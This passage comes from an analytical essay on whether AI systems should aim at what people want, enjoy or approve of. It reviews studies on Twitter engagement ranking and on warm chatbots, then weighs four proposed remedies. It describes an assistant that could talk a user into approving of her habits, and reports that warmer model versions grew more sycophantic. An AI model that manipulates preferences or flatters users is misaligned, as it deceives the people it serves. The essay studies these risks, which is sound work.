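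Moreish content is not always bad for the user. Suppose that more moreish items are also better, so that *v* rises by 0.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1. If a company raises moreishness from 0 to 0.5, her benefit rises from 5 to 6, but it falls to zero at about 0.9, where engagement peaks.

The model shows that a proxy can fail even when nobody is chasing profit. But Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's benefit by her reflective side's preferences, which they treat as her real ones, rather than by her pleasure. They also assume that she gets nothing from items she views after she has had enough. A hedonist would object that she may still enjoy those items, just as a tenth crisp can still taste good.

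In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

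Users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had selected, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the most recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's selection also made them angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so at least for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one users said they preferred.

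These results fit the idea that engagement tracks "wanting", but they don't establish it. Someone may reply to an infuriating tweet on an urge or because she thinks it is important to correct a lie. The results do show that engagement is a mixed measure, since the same selection raised both happiness and anger.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate wanting from liking in people's use of AI, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if they were building a friendship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the different versions and asked them to talk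 to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

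Meanwhile, attachment grew. Every week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Those who used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder, and their sadness rose faster over the month. At the end, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Yet their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the cold versions.

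Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". They classified 23 per cent of participants as having growing sadness and falling liking, although 45 per cent showed increases in both. They estimate that one more person would show the first pattern for every 23 people given relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI, or for every 11 if people also talked to it about their emotions.

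Their measure of wanting is very different from the one in the rat experiments. Being sad that something is over is a feeling of loss, not a pull towards a reward. A person can be sad to leave a job without feeling any urge to go back to the office. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The researchers also paid people to turn up, so attendance is weak evidence of how strongly they were drawn to the model.

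In Kirk and colleagues' one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. But people who had used relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so overall than people who had used relationship-avoiding ones. A more informative study would let people open the chatbot whenever they liked, without pay, and record how often a notification led them to open it and how much they then enjoyed the conversation.

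The trial gives better evidence about using ratings as a proxy. AI companies often train their models on people's preferences within a single conversation, which is when the warm versions had their biggest advantage. A company that relied on these ratings would overestimate how much people would like a friendly model after a month. The same problem could affect mood, since the relationship-seeking versions improved mood more after each conversation, but by less as the weeks went on. The trial's model was already much smaller than the leading systems, so people may react differently to newer companions.

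### Four proposed remedies

One remedy is to collect different kinds of feedback and keep them separate. Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the company trains the AI to score well on that prediction. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) object that this combines all preferences into a single score, so a deep moral commitment counts in the same way as a passing taste.

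Researchers analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49 per cent asked for it, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. They can't express that distinction by choosing between two answers.

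With separate scores, the woman's assistant could see that she "wants" the videos but neither enjoys nor approves of them. It couldn't work out what to do next from the scores alone. Adding up her three scores gives 14 for the videos and 17 each for the comedy and the violin, so someone still has to decide how much each kind of feedback matters.

A second remedy is to give the AI a better account of what people value. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that preferences are not enough because they leave out the reasons behind a choice. He cites a test in which children receive the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. An observer who relied on their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

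Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that people associate with good or bad feeling because of past rewards. He proposes that an AI should prioritize what people "like" over what they merely "want", since wanting may be closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. His proposal would steer the assistant away from the videos, but it would also give little weight to the school that Victor founded and never enjoyed.

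Sotala's work is more helpful on de Blanc's problem. American law once held that landowners owned all the airspace above their land, which would have made every flight a trespass. Once aeroplanes existed, Congress made the airways public. Sotala thinks this seemed right because it took little from landowners and made flight possible. A machine given only the old rule could not have worked this out. Similarly, an AI that had learned that people value pleasure for how it feels would have a reason to translate "pleasure" as felt enjoyment, even if "wanting" better preserved its old predictions.

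A third remedy is to aim at more than happiness. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose training AI to support human flourishing, which they say includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life. They argue that most safety work specifies what a system should avoid but not what good it should aim for. Their group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the proposal is a research programme and not yet a tested method.

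Flourishing is harder to fake with an electrode, because it includes friendship and achievement, which stimulation alone does not provide. But it resembles an objective list of goods, so a system could impose its makers' idea of a good life on people who reject it. To avoid this paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to choose the goals themselves. On their view, an assistant that keeps a woman practising the violin has her consent if she asked it to, but is imposing on her if a company made that decision. The distinction is sensible, although it depends on her choice of goals being her own.

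The last remedy is for the system to remain uncertain about what happiness is. De Blanc suggests that in practice an agent might assign probabilities to many possible models of the world and translate its goal for each one. An assistant could treat theories of happiness the same way. Suppose it gives a probability of 10 per cent to the theory that happiness is satisfied "wanting", 60 per cent to enjoyment and 30 per cent to approval. Weighting the woman's scores by these probabilities gives 3.3 for the videos, 6.7 for the comedy and 6.0 for the violin. If it swapped the probabilities for enjoyment and approval, the violin would score highest, but the videos would still come last.

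Uncertainty about the theories offers less protection when scores have no upper limit. Suppose the assistant invents a video that scores 100 for "wanting" and nothing for enjoyment or approval. Its weighted score is 10, which beats everything else, even though the assistant thinks the theory that favors it is probably false. Capping every score at 10 would reduce the video's total to 1, but it would also make the assistant ignore any pleasure beyond 10, which a hedonist would want justified.

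### Can people's considered approval go wrong?

Each of these remedies relies at some point on what people would approve of after thinking about it. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend building on ideal preferences, roughly what people would want under better conditions, such as having more information. This seems safer than relying on clicks, but an assistant that maximises the woman's approval can either give her better evenings or persuade her that the evenings she already has are good. It will talk her into admiring short videos if that is easier than getting her to practise.

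The chatbot trial suggests the worry is realistic. A company that asked people at the end of the month whether they wanted more AI companionship would be measuring a preference that its own product had helped create. Kirk and colleagues also found that making the model warmer made it more sycophantic. In tests without participants, its average sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than any used in the trial.

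People can also be mistaken when nobody is manipulating them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference in response to being asked about it. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. Asking people what they approve of can therefore shape their answer. In a simulation by Milli and colleagues, a feed based on stated preferences contained less anger than Twitter's, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have produced a better feed.

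Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI changes people's preferences rather than treat those preferences as fixed targets. They favor changes that people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. But it is hard to decide whether to ask for that endorsement before or after the change. If only the woman's earlier preferences count, the assistant can never introduce her to an instrument she will come to love, but if only her later ones count, it could give her something like the billionaire's pill, which makes people want a life that doesn't appeal to them now.

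It would be better to also ask how the change came about, for instance whether she knew what the assistant was doing and could have stopped it. Her enjoyment ratings from the evenings themselves would be a further check, because they might stay low if the assistant had merely talked her into approving of the videos. But low ratings would not prove manipulation, since she may sincerely value her violin practice more than she enjoys it.
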